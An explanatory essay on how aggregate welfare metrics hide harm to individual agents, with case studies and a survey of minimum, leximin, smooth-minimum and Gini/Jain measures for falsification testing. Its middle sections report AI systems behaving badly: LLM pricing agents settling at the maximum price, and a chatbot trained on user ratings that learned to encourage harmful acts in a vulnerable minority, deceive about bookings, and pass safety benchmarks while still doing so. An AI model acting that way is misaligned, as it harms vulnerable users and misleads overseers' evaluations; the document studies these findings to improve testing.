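The Allegro test shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Allegro was designed to tolerate losses of up to 5%. A single flow with 2% loss filled the link, and two flows that both had 2% loss shared it fairly. The lopsided result appeared only when the two flows had different loss rates. A tester who checks one flow at a time, or applies the same disturbance to all flows, would not find this problem.

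These tests don't match the theorem exactly. BBR and PCC make some random choices, while the theorem assumes a deterministic algorithm, and the two BBR flows had different round-trip times even before any jitter. A ten-to-one ratio is also far from an unlimited one. A flow with 8 megabits per second can still carry a video call, so whether its user suffers depends on what the flow is for.

Not every algorithm fails this badly. Arun and colleagues simulated Reno and Cubic, two older algorithms that react to lost packets, on a slow link where one receiver acknowledged packets only in groups of up to four. The faster flow got 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one with Reno and 3.2 times with Cubic. The gap stayed limited because the faster flow eventually filled the link, lost packets and slowed down, which gave the slower flow time to catch up. Arun and colleagues used an automated checker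 to prove that two flows using this general type of algorithm cannot starve each other without limit within ten round trips, given a large enough buffer. They left longer periods to future work.

They also counted a scenario as realistic only if real equipment could produce the behaviour and the behaviour did not depend on a string of coincidences, which would become less likely the longer it continued. A long starvation with one lasting cause therefore qualifies, though adaptive stress testing would tend to penalize it for its length.

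According to the theorem, an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: high throughput, a small and stable delay, and freedom from starvation. Arun and colleagues suggested that designers let the delay vary by at least half the expected jitter. They also noted that an algorithm can achieve all three goals if the designer knows an upper limit on the speed of the link.

Four years later, *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presented the first congestion control algorithm with a proven limit on unfairness under jitter. Existing algorithms derive the fair sending rate from delay or packet loss, so a little noise in the signal causes a large error in the rate. FRCC uses the signal only to convey how many flows share the link, and it estimates the link's capacity separately. This probably helps because the number of flows varies over a much smaller range than link speed. A sender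 that mistakes two flows for three takes a third of the link instead of half, which is unfair but far from starvation.

Agarwal and colleagues built FRCC into the Linux kernel and tested it with artificial jitter, unequal round-trip times and several bottlenecks. The results closely matched the proven limits, and flows shared capacity fairly in conditions where leading algorithms starved some of them. They list Reno among the algorithms that starve flows under jitter, a worse assessment of Reno than the 2022 tests supported. FRCC's results suggest that a better algorithm could have prevented the ratios in the table.

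### AI sellers and a total that cannot move

Economists often use total welfare, the buyers' gains plus the sellers' profits, as the aggregate metric for a market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which this total is the same at any price.

Sellers of an identical product set prices each period, and buyers purchase 1,000 units from the cheapest seller. A unit costs 0.10 to supply and is worth 0.36 to a buyer, which is also the highest price allowed. Every unit therefore sells, and total welfare each period is always 1,000 × 0.26 = 260. Buyers keep 247 of the 260 if the price is 0.113, but only 38 if it is 0.322.

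The outcome depended heavily on how the researchers connected the language models to the market:

| Sellers | Runs | Price | Buyers' share of total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that update a mix of prices every 25 periods from a summary of their own results | 10 | 0.113 | 95% |
| Two agents that name one price each period and can read the full price history, including their rival's prices | 5 | 0.322 | 15% |
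| Four agents of the second kind | 1 | 0.360 | 0% |

In the four-seller run, every seller charged the maximum price from period 74 onward, and they split the profit equally. The prompts told the agents to set prices independently and not to communicate with competitors. A tester looking for failures in total welfare would have scored all three rows at 260.

Splitting total welfare into buyers' and sellers' shares doesn't show how the members of each group fared. In one run with three sellers, buyers kept 95% of total welfare, but one seller took all of the remaining profit in the last 100 periods, leaving the other two with nothing. The profit at stake was small, about 13 per period, and this was a single run.

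Bichler and colleagues also simulated a market with differing products, where total welfare can fall because buyers can refuse to buy when prices are high. Agents that could read the full price history reduced total welfare per period by 13% from the competitive outcome, from 116.1 to 101.1. Buyers' welfare fell by 53%, from 71.5 to 33.7, while profits rose from 44.6 to 67.4. The fall in total welfare understated the buyers' loss because the sellers' gains offset about 60% of it.

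This harm isn't concentrated, because the buyers in the first market are all alike, pay the same price, and make up one whole side of the market. As Bichler and colleagues point out, the average price in that setting measures the buyers' loss exactly, so a tester who reports each side separately would catch it without a new metric.

### Shopping agents that end up below their fallback

Buyers can also lose out to one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones, each a different model. Each agent turns its user's wishes into weights on six features, such as battery life and sound quality. An allocation rule finds the combination of features along which the products differ most, ranks both products and agents by it, and matches them in order.

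An agent's fallback value is what it would get on average from a random draw, and its gain is the value of the product it receives minus this fallback. Over 100 randomly generated markets, the rule produced a mean gain of 19.44, compared with about zero for random assignment. It still left 15.6% of agents below their fallback, compared with 50.3% under random assignment.

In one market from the same work, total utility reached 1,467.6, or 99.1% of the highest possible total, but one agent did worse than its fallback. Aldridge also computed the Nash product of all the agents' gains, raising any gain below 0.01 to 0.01 so that one loser would not reduce the product to zero. By that measure, the rule reached only about 0.27% of the best value among all 3.6 million possible assignments. A far more balanced assignment therefore existed, but a metric based on total utility could hardly have favoured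 it, because the total was already within 1% of its maximum.

Some of the losses were unavoidable. Aldridge gives an example with three agents who all rank three products in the same order, so one of them has to take the worst product. All six assignments leave at least one agent below its fallback. In the assignment with the highest total, the gains are 15.24, 7.80 and −12.54. Only 22 of the 100 random markets passed a test for whether an assignment could satisfy everyone. The test simplifies the agents' preferences, but the result suggests that no rule could have reduced the 15.6% to zero.

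The losses are also mild compared with starvation. Every agent received a pair of headphones, and an agent fell below the fallback if its pair suited the user less well than an average one. The share of agents below the fallback doesn't show how far below it they were.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulated market, in which AI agents order food and services for customers from agents that represent businesses. The main score is consumer welfare, the sum of what customers gain from their purchases. When the search function returned the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible score. But all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A business with a good offer could lose nearly all its orders because it replied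 slowly, and the score would not record that loss because it counts only customers' gains.

### Agents that run out of energy for the group

In the cases so far, a tester chose the aggregate metric and the agents pursued their own goals. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), an aggregate is the agents' own goal. Five small language models share a simulation where generating text uses energy, and larger models use more for each token, a short piece of text. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions correctly. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down and can return only if another agent donates energy to it.

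The researchers ran the simulation five times with every agent told to maximise its own energy, and five times with every agent told to maximise the total energy of all agents. Each run lasted at most 30 rounds.

| Agent | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Rounds active, total-energy goal | Runs with a shutdown, own-energy goal | Runs with a shutdown, total-energy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 40% |
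| 2 (small) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (small) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 (larger) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 (larger) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Sum | 109.2 | 112.2 | | |

Under the total-energy goal, 29% of agent 1's actions were donations. Nearly all donations in the group went to the two larger agents, and some donors gave away so much that they shut down. Agent 1 lost more than six rounds on average and shut down in two of five runs, but the sum of active rounds rose slightly, from 109.2 to 112.2. A tester who judged by that sum would conclude that the shared goal had helped survival a little.

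The donations probably didn't serve the goal that prompted them. Under the shared goal, agent 4 earned only 0.45 units of energy from its jobs for each unit it spent, and agent 5 earned 0.36, so most of what they received was lost to the group. None of the five agents earned as much as it spent. Hansen and colleagues report no total for the group's energy, but these figures give little reason to think it was high. This is a poor example of a high total that hides harm, but it does show that agents told to maximise a total may give up their own survival for it, even when doing so doesn't raise the total.

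How often agents shut down or donated depended on the rules. When the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent shut down and none donated. When they kept the charge but removed the phase in which agents advise each other, which also uses energy, agent 1 still made donations in 13% of its actions but shut down in only one of five runs. The numbers are rough, because each setting had five runs and used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The number of rounds in which agent 1 was active had a standard deviation of 8.8.

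Exclusion was clearer in the own-energy runs. Both larger agents shut down in every run, agent 5 after about five rounds on average, and nobody donated to bring them back. The three smaller agents stayed active throughout and earned more than they spent. For much of each run, an average over active agents would have included only these three.

### Training on user ratings

The cases above concern software agents or simplified buyers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies harm to chatbot users, though the users were simulated. It examines what happens when developers train a model to get a thumbs-up from the people it talks to.

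The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each training round, it chatted with users simulated by other language models. The users gave positive or negative ratings, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of the responses that earned good ratings. In one setting, users discussed personal problems with the chatbot as they might with a therapist. Some wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them.

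When all users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to keep giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in the users' background descriptions. In the main experiment, vulnerable users had traits that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without those traits.

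A model maximises total ratings by treating the groups differently, because encouraging everybody would lose the approval of the 98% and giving everybody sound advice would miss the ratings of the 2%. Exploiting even a small group raises the total if it doesn't lower ratings from everyone else.

The harm is hard to find in a sample because so few conversations involve vulnerable users. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations will see at most about 20 of them. Standard tests were even less likely to reveal the harm, since their questions lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran the 2% model through public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, and it scored no differently from the original model.

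A starved network flow has low throughput, but the harmed users here give high ratings, so they appear at least as well off as everyone else in a welfare vector made of ratings. Replacing the mean rating with the minimum or an inequality index would not help, because the vector contains no low entry. The tester needs a different measure of welfare, such as a separate judgement of whether the advice was harmful.

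Two attempted remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a travel-booking setting it led to subtler behaviour. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all.

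The experiment used small models that are several generations old, although Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test with real users, partly for ethical reasons. The results show what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful advice, but don't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

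A related problem later appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its main model at the time, GPT-4o, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Its tests before the release, including a trial with a small number of users, had generally looked good. The flattery was not confined to a vulnerable minority, so the episode supports the general concern about ratings but does not confirm the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

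### Which cases show real harm

Congestion control provides the strongest evidence. Arun and colleagues used real implementations to measure both the healthy total throughput and each flow's share of it, and a later algorithm suggests that the harm was avoidable. It is still unclear how much a user would suffer at a tenth of the faster flow's speed. The wireless simulation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because it doesn't establish how little the starved links received.

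The most serious harm is in the study of user ratings, where a chatbot encouraged drug use and violence while its ratings rose. Those users were simulated, but the same advice could harm a real person. In the Energy Society, agents did shut down, and a tester would have to decide whether a shutdown matters in itself or only because the agent's work is lost. The group's total energy was probably low too, so measuring it might well have revealed the problem.

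The pricing study shows a substantial loss to simulated buyers, but total welfare by construction could not reflect it, so the constant 260 shows only that the metric was unsuitable. The consumer score in Magentic Marketplace was also unsuitable, because it excluded the slow businesses. The headphone market is an intermediate case, because its mean could have reflected the losses, but other agents' gains outweighed them. Those losses were minor and partly unavoidable, and a falsifier that reported every one as a failure would make it hard to find the cases in which an agent gets nothing.

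## The minimum: judging a system by its worst-off agent

In the headphone market, the mean looked healthy because some agents' gains outweighed other agents' losses. *Minimum welfare*, min(w₁, …, wₙ), is the score of the worst-off agent, so other agents' gains cannot offset that agent's losses. To compute it, a tester has to know who is worst off but not by how much.

*Leximin* refines the minimum by breaking ties. To compare two runs, the tester sorts each welfare vector from lowest to highest and prefers the run whose lowest score is higher. If the lowest scores are equal, the tester compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

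| Case | Minimum | Distance from a threshold of 5 | Leximin rank (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: five agents lose everything | 0 | fails | 1 |
| C: one agent loses everything | 0 | fails | 2 |
| E: everyone loses 8 | 2 | fails | 3 |
| A: everyone loses 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Starting state | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

A threshold of 5 on the minimum flags only B, C and E, which is probably what most people would want. No threshold on the mean flags only these three, because B and C have higher means than A.

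But the minimum gives B and C the same score, although B has five victims and C has one. It also leaves out every score above the lowest. In case C, the minimum would still be 0 if the other 99 agents fell from 10.1 to 1 or rose to 1,000. Leximin ranks B below C, but it also ranks C below E, and would do so even if every agent in E had only 0.01.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tested the minimum against four conditions for a fair objective, and it failed two. The first, a strict Pareto condition, requires the score to rise if one agent gains and nobody loses. The minimum doesn't rise in case D, though leximin ranks D above the starting state. The second condition requires that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on the ratio between each agent's two scores. Suppose two agents get 1 and 4 in one outcome and 2 and 3 in another. The minimum is higher in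 the second outcome. If the tester measures the first agent in units a tenth the size, the scores become 10 and 4 in the first outcome and 20 and 3 in the second, and the minimum is higher in the first. A tester who uses the minimum therefore needs to put all agents on a common scale first.

### Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's objection

The best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Its premises are roughly these:

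1. The rules of a society are just if free and equal people would agree to them in a fair situation.
2. A fair situation prevents people from tailoring the rules to their own advantage. Rawls therefore imagines them choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows their own class, talents or aims in life.
3. Behind the veil, people have no sound basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular place.
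4. They care little about what they could gain above the level that the most cautious choice would guarantee.
5. Some of the alternatives could leave them in a position that hardly anyone could accept.

Rawls concludes that people choosing a society without knowing their place in it would compare societies by the worst place in each, much as they would if an enemy were assigning their places. Economists call this the *maximin* rule because it maximises the minimum.

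Rawls's own principle is narrower than taking the minimum of a welfare vector. It applies to a society's basic institutions, and only after equal liberties and fair opportunities are secure. It compares people by income, wealth and other all-purpose goods instead of welfare. Rawls's worst-off are a group, such as everyone with less than half the median income, rather than the one person who is worst off.

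John Harsanyi, whose argument for adding up welfare appeared earlier, rejected the third premise. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argued that people who know nothing about their place in society should consider every place equally likely, and would then choose the society with the highest average utility. Anyone who looks only at the worst outcome acts as if it were almost certain to happen, and Harsanyi thought this led to absurd choices. In one of his examples, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would take the dull job. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough medicine for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought that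 under Rawls's principle the medicine would go to the second patient, who is worse off.

Rawls answered that maximin is meant for the basic structure of a society, not for small decisions such as a doctor's. The example of flying to a better job also doesn't meet maximin's conditions, since people have good estimates of how often planes crash and the better job is worth a lot. Rawls thought ignorance alone was too weak a basis for assuming equal probabilities in a choice that also binds one's descendants. Harsanyi doubted that a basic moral principle could hold for large decisions and fail for small ones.

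For a tester, the answer depends on the system. In case B, the third premise is doubtful, because anyone can see that 5 agents in 100 starve. But the other 95 gain only half a point each, which fits the fourth premise. If the score measures drinking water, the fifth premise also holds, and the case for treating B as worse than A is strong. If it measures download speed, few people would call a score of zero for one afternoon unacceptable, and Harsanyi's average seems the better guide.

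### Masking

A falsifier that minimises the lowest agent's score will search for starvation, as the earlier example with four agents showed, but only one agent's score counts at a time. Suppose 100 agents share a server and the failure threshold is 1. One agent has a poor connection and scores 3 in every run, while the rest score about 10. The falsifier finds a disturbance that lowers another agent's score from 10 to 4. The minimum is still 3, so the falsifier gets no credit, even though a slightly stronger disturbance might have starved that agent completely. Researchers call this effect *masking*.

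Hall and colleagues describe the same property from the designer's perspective. When a controller improves the minimum step by step, each step helps only the agent that is worst off at that moment. If several agents tie for last place, the objective has no unique slope, and the controller may fail to settle.

The choice of units can make masking worse. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) discusses a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score for this requirement combines an engine margin that can run into thousands with a speed margin of a few tens. The engine margin can completely hide the speed margin, and measuring revolutions per hour would make the engine margin 60 times larger.

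Their remedy is to search for a violation of each part separately. A *multi-armed bandit* algorithm chooses which part to work on next, balancing trying each part against returning to the one with the best reward so far. The reward is the fraction by which the search has lowered that part's score so far, so the units cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference, and the method outperformed Breach, a leading falsification tool.

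A welfare tester could run a separate search for each agent or each type of agent. A single starving agent violates the requirement that nobody starves, so any one of these searches can find a violation on its own. The agent with the poor connection would then no longer hide the others. The drawbacks are that the tester would have to run 100 searches and that the bandit would spend most of its runs on the agents whose scores fall most easily.

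### Flat regions and easy finds

Scores such as litres of water can't go below zero. Once one agent has nothing, the minimum stays at 0 whatever happens to the rest, so the falsifier can't lower the score further by harming a second agent. This matters little in adaptive stress testing, where the run ends at the first failure, but it matters a lot if the tester wants to find the worst failure the system can produce.

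Leximin gives the search something further to optimize, but no formula can turn it into a single number if scores can take any value. Rounding the scores solves this. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) used rounding for a different purpose in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*. They wanted a search to satisfy limits on its inputs, such as never pressing the throttle and brake together, before trying to make the system fail. They rounded each objective to a fixed number of levels and weighted it by a power of that number, so that progress on a lower priority could never make up for failure on a higher one.

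For leximin with ten levels, this means writing the agents' levels as the digits of one number, starting with the worst-off agent. The number would begin with one zero in case C and five in case B, so a falsifier that minimises it would select B. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 15 digits, enough for the 15 worst-off agents.

Flat regions also occur before any failure if the score changes in steps. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) describes a car benchmark where the score changes almost in jumps depending on the gear, and its slope can be zero. Many optimisers follow the slope, so they get little guidance there. A welfare score that records only whether an agent got served has the same problem.

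The minimum also doesn't show whether the harm was avoidable. Some agents, such as a sensor with a dead battery or a customer whose order no supplier can fill, will do badly under any rules. Their scores are the easiest to bring to zero, and adaptive stress testing favors the most probable failure, so the search will probably return one of them again and again. The tester has to screen out such agents because designers learn nothing about their allocation rules from these failures.

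### Scores built from minima in temporal logic

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have dealt with masking and flat regions for years. They often write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Each requirement has a *robustness* score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The score for "speed stays below 120" is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during the run. In general, "and" and "always" take the minimum of their parts' scores, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

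The requirement "every agent always has at least θ" therefore has the robustness

min over agents i and times t of wᵢ(t) − θ,

where wᵢ(t) is agent i's score at time t. If the tester summarises each agent's run by its lowest score, this is exactly the distance M(w) − θ with the minimum as the metric, so attempts to improve robustness scores apply to minimum welfare too.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes another weakness besides masking, which it calls *locality*, meaning that a single moment determines the score. In a welfare test, one bad second for one agent can decide the result of a run of several hours.

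The plain minimum and maximum are still in use, for example in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which tests language models as the search program. There are many alternatives, most of which either average over the parts or replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. According to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a single formula called the generalised mean covers a large share of these alternatives.

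### Averaged scores

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) averages the score over time so that a near miss earns some credit. In one of its tests, the falsifier has to get a simulated car into fourth gear within 4 seconds. The plain score has only two values, for success and failure, so a run that reaches fourth gear after 6 seconds scores the same as one that never does. The averaged score also measures what fraction of the time from 4 to 10 seconds passes before the car reaches fourth gear. The search works towards a score of zero, so a run that gets there after 6 seconds, which scores 1/3, is better than one that takes 9 seconds, which scores 5/6.

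The table shows how many trials succeeded, with up to 1,000 simulated runs per trial.

| What the falsifier had to achieve | Plain score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Engine below 2,000 revolutions a minute for 40 seconds | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Over 85 km/h within 10 seconds, engine always below 4,500 revolutions | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

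The gain was largest where the plain score was all or nothing. A test that requires every agent to be served within 1,000 steps also has an all-or-nothing score. If the search is looking for failures, scoring the longest wait would show which harmless runs came closest to failing. If it is looking for runs that pass, the score could instead measure how soon after the deadline service came, which would show which failing runs were nearest to passing.

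However, an average that counts good moments as positive and bad ones as negative again lets the good compensate for the bad, so a positive score no longer shows that the system met the requirement. Akazaki and Hasuo avoid this by keeping separate scores for the positive and negative parts.

Mehdipour and colleagues average over the parts of a requirement as well as over time. If any part fails, they add up only the failures and divide by the total number of parts, so that successes can't offset them. If each part is "agent i has at least 5" and there is no further rescaling, case C scores −0.05, B −0.25 and E −3. The score distinguishes one victim from five. Dividing by the number of parts makes the score smaller in size as the population grows, but it remains negative as long as any agent is below the threshold.

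One test compared the plain minimum with an averaged score on a simulated automatic transmission. The engine had to stay at or below 4,000 revolutions a minute and the car's speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds. The search needed 35 evaluations to find a first violation with the plain minimum and 56 with the averaged score. But the plain minimum depended entirely on the engine, even though the car also exceeded its speed limit after 20 seconds. The averaged score led to a more severe failure, with larger and longer violations of both limits, but it took 138 evaluations to reach its worst run, compared with 107 for the plain minimum.

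This score can hide an agent that is close to failing if the others have large margins. As long as no part has failed, the score is a geometric mean of the margins: add 1 to each margin, multiply the results, take the nth root and subtract 1. Suppose four agents all have margins of 0.4 in one run, while in another, three have 0.6 and the fourth is about to fail at 0.01. The first run scores 0.40 and the second 0.43. A falsifier would treat the first run as closer to failure and move away from the one in which an agent was nearly starving. The averaged score is therefore better for making an existing failure worse than for finding the first agent to fail.

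### Smooth minimums

A smooth minimum lets every agent's score move the objective, with the most influence going to the worst-off. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, use the standard formula

smin(w) = −(1/k) · log(e^(−k·w₁) + … + e^(−k·wₙ)),

where log is the natural logarithm and k is a positive number that the tester chooses. The result is never above the true minimum and at most log(n)/k below it. The gap is largest when all agents have the same score, and it shrinks as k grows. The influence of agent i is e^(−k·wᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms for all agents. (Gilpin and colleagues print this expression without the minus signs, which would give the best-off agent the most influence.)

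In the masking example, one agent has 3 and a disturbance pushes another from 10 to 4, but the true minimum stays at 3. With k = 1, the smooth minimum falls from 2.91 to 2.62, so the adversary gets some credit. After the disturbance, the agent with 3 has 69% of the influence on the smooth minimum and the agent with 4 has 25%. With k = 10, the second agent's influence is below 0.01%, so its loss is masked again.

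The choice of k also changes how the five cases compare:

| Case | True minimum | Smooth minimum, k = 1 | Smooth minimum, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone loses 1 | 9 | 4.39 | 8.54 |
| B: five agents lose everything | 0 | −1.61 | −0.16 |
| C: one agent loses everything | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 10 | 5.40 | 9.54 |
| E: everyone loses 8 | 2 | −2.61 | 1.54 |

Both versions score B below C, unlike the true minimum. With k = 1, however, E gets the lowest score, so a falsifier that minimised this score would select E over a case where a few agents starve. A's score also drops below the threshold of 5, although every agent in A still has 9.

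Gilpin and colleagues designed their smooth measure for control, where an estimate that is too low is the safe kind of error. A positive smooth score guarantees that the system meets the requirement, a property they call *soundness*, but some acceptable plans get a negative score. In falsification, these low scores can cause false alarms like the one above. A tester should therefore use the smooth minimum to guide the search and the true minimum to decide whether a run has failed.

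One option is to change k during the search. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common practice in deep learning of starting with a rough approximation and sharpening it towards the end. However, *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool that computes robustness scores, offers no numerical guarantee for its smooth versions when scores or settings are extreme.

A newer alternative, *sparsemax*, gives no influence to agents who are well off. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan the movements of two robot arms. To approximate a minimum, sparsemax sets a cut-off so that the agents' shortfalls below it add up to a chosen number γ. Each agent's influence is its shortfall divided by γ. If one agent scores 3, another scores 4, the other 98 score 10, and γ = 3, then the cut-off is 5. The first agent gets two thirds of the influence, the second gets one third,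 and the others get none. The result is at most γ/2 below the true minimum, however many agents there are, whereas the gap for the standard formula grows with log(n).

Damera and colleagues found that their method solved planning problems up to 27 times faster than a version based on the standard formula. They did not test it in a falsifier. The speedup came from calculating slopes through a known model, which a tester with a black-box simulator can't do. That tester would still benefit from a score that responds to the second-worst agent.

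### Noise and population size

The minimum tends to fall as the population grows, even if the system treats nobody worse. This happens, for example, when no agent suffers any particular harm and each one's score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.

| Agents | Expected minimum | Chance that at least one agent is below 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 1% |
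| 100 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | almost 100% |

A threshold of 7 that rarely gives a false alarm with 10 agents will give one in nearly every run with 10,000. A tester who compares the minimum of a small pilot with that of the full system would wrongly conclude that growth had harmed somebody. Taking the worst moment as well as the worst agent adds to the problem, because 100 agents scored in 100 independent time windows, each with the same variation, produce as many chances for a low score as 10,000 agents scored once.

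A falsifier makes this worse because it picks the lowest result from many runs. After 1,000 runs with 100 agents each, the lowest score would be about 5.6 by chance alone. If the falsifier controls the random seeds, as in the collision-avoidance tests by Lee and colleagues, it may simply find an unlucky seed.

Complete starvation still stands out, since a score of 0 is ten standard deviations below the average. Partial harm is harder to detect. An agent that loses 2 points will score about 8, while the lowest of 99 unharmed agents will typically score about 7.5.

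Averaging each agent's score over 25 repeated runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 and raise the expected minimum for 100 agents to 9.5. An agent that always loses 2 points would then be easy to spot. But averaging hides starvation that strikes a different agent each time, as case C showed. A tester should therefore also keep the minimum from each run and compare it with the minimums from undisturbed runs of the same size. If a different agent ends up at 0 in every run, the scenario still causes starvation, because chance alone would leave a different agent at about 7.5 each time.

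## Inequality indices: the Gini coefficient and Jain's index

The minimum is the same in case B, which has five victims, as in case C, which has one. An inequality index avoids this problem because it uses every agent's score to measure how unevenly welfare is distributed.

The *Gini coefficient*, which the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, compares every agent with every other. The tester adds up the differences between all pairs of scores, ignoring their signs, and divides by a multiple of the total:

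G(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ wᵢ)

The double sum counts each pair twice. If three agents have scores of 1, 2 and 3, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 4, or 8 when counted twice. The scores total 6, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 and the Gini coefficient is 8/36, or about 0.22. The coefficient is 0 when all agents have the same score. When one agent has the entire total, it is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three agents and 0.99 for a hundred.

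*Jain's index* comes from computer networking, where Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted to measure how evenly users share a resource:

J(w) = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (n · Σᵢ wᵢ²)

For the scores 1, 2 and 3, the square of the sum is 36 and the sum of the squares is 14, so Jain's index is 36/(3 × 14), or about 0.86. A higher Jain's index means more equality, so a falsifier that searches for inequality maximises the Gini coefficient but minimises Jain's index.

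*Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (Dniestrzański, 2015) shows that the two formulas differ in one exponent. Squaring every difference in the Gini formula and every score in its denominator gives exactly 1 − J. Because of this squaring, extreme scores have more influence on Jain's index than on the Gini coefficient.

The World Bank and the OECD use the Gini coefficient as a headline indicator, according to *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025). It is also common in simulated societies. GovSim, the benchmark in which language models harvest a shared resource, measures equality as 1 − G, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) report on a scale of 0 to 100 in *Cooperate or Collapse*. This equality score makes up an eighth of the overall result in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. For their apple-gathering games, Wei and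 colleagues replace n with n − 1 in the denominator so that equality is exactly 0 when one agent takes everything. Jain's index remains popular for networks, and Wang and Xie (2026) use it in *FairTest* to search for unfair outcomes among trained agents.

### A few victims in a large population

Suppose k of n agents get nothing and each of the others gets the same amount a. Only pairs of one starved and one served agent differ, each by a. There are k(n − k) such pairs, so

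G = 2k(n − k)a / (2n · (n − k)a) = k/n.

For Jain's index, the total is (n − k)a and the squares add up to (n − k)a², so

J = (n − k)²a² / (n · (n − k)a²) = (n − k)/n = 1 − k/n.

Both indices therefore measure the share of agents who get nothing, whatever a is. According to Dniestrzański, this is one of four conditions that only the Gini coefficient satisfies together. He calls it a kind of "poverty counter".

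| Case | Gini coefficient | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 1 |
| A: everyone loses 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: five agents lose everything | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C: one agent loses everything | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| E: everyone loses 8 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the mean, the indices can't hide starvation behind other agents' gains. They also never understate the share of agents with nothing. Dniestrzański shows that the Gini coefficient is at least as high as that share, even if the other agents have unequal scores. A tester who fails every run with a Gini coefficient of 0.05 or higher will therefore catch every run in which at least 5% of agents get nothing.

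Most runs of the harmless population from the last section would also cross that threshold. Its 100 agents draw their scores from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The Gini coefficient of a normal distribution is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean (*Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations*, 2025), and for this population the coefficient is about 0.056. Jain's index is about 0.99, the same as in case C.

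A tester who knows that ordinary variation produces a Gini coefficient of 0.056 can look for a rise above it. With the same variation among the served agents, the five victims in case B would raise the coefficient to about 0.10, which stands out, but the single victim in case C would raise it only to about 0.065. As the population grows, one victim's contribution shrinks towards zero while the contribution from ordinary variation stays the same.

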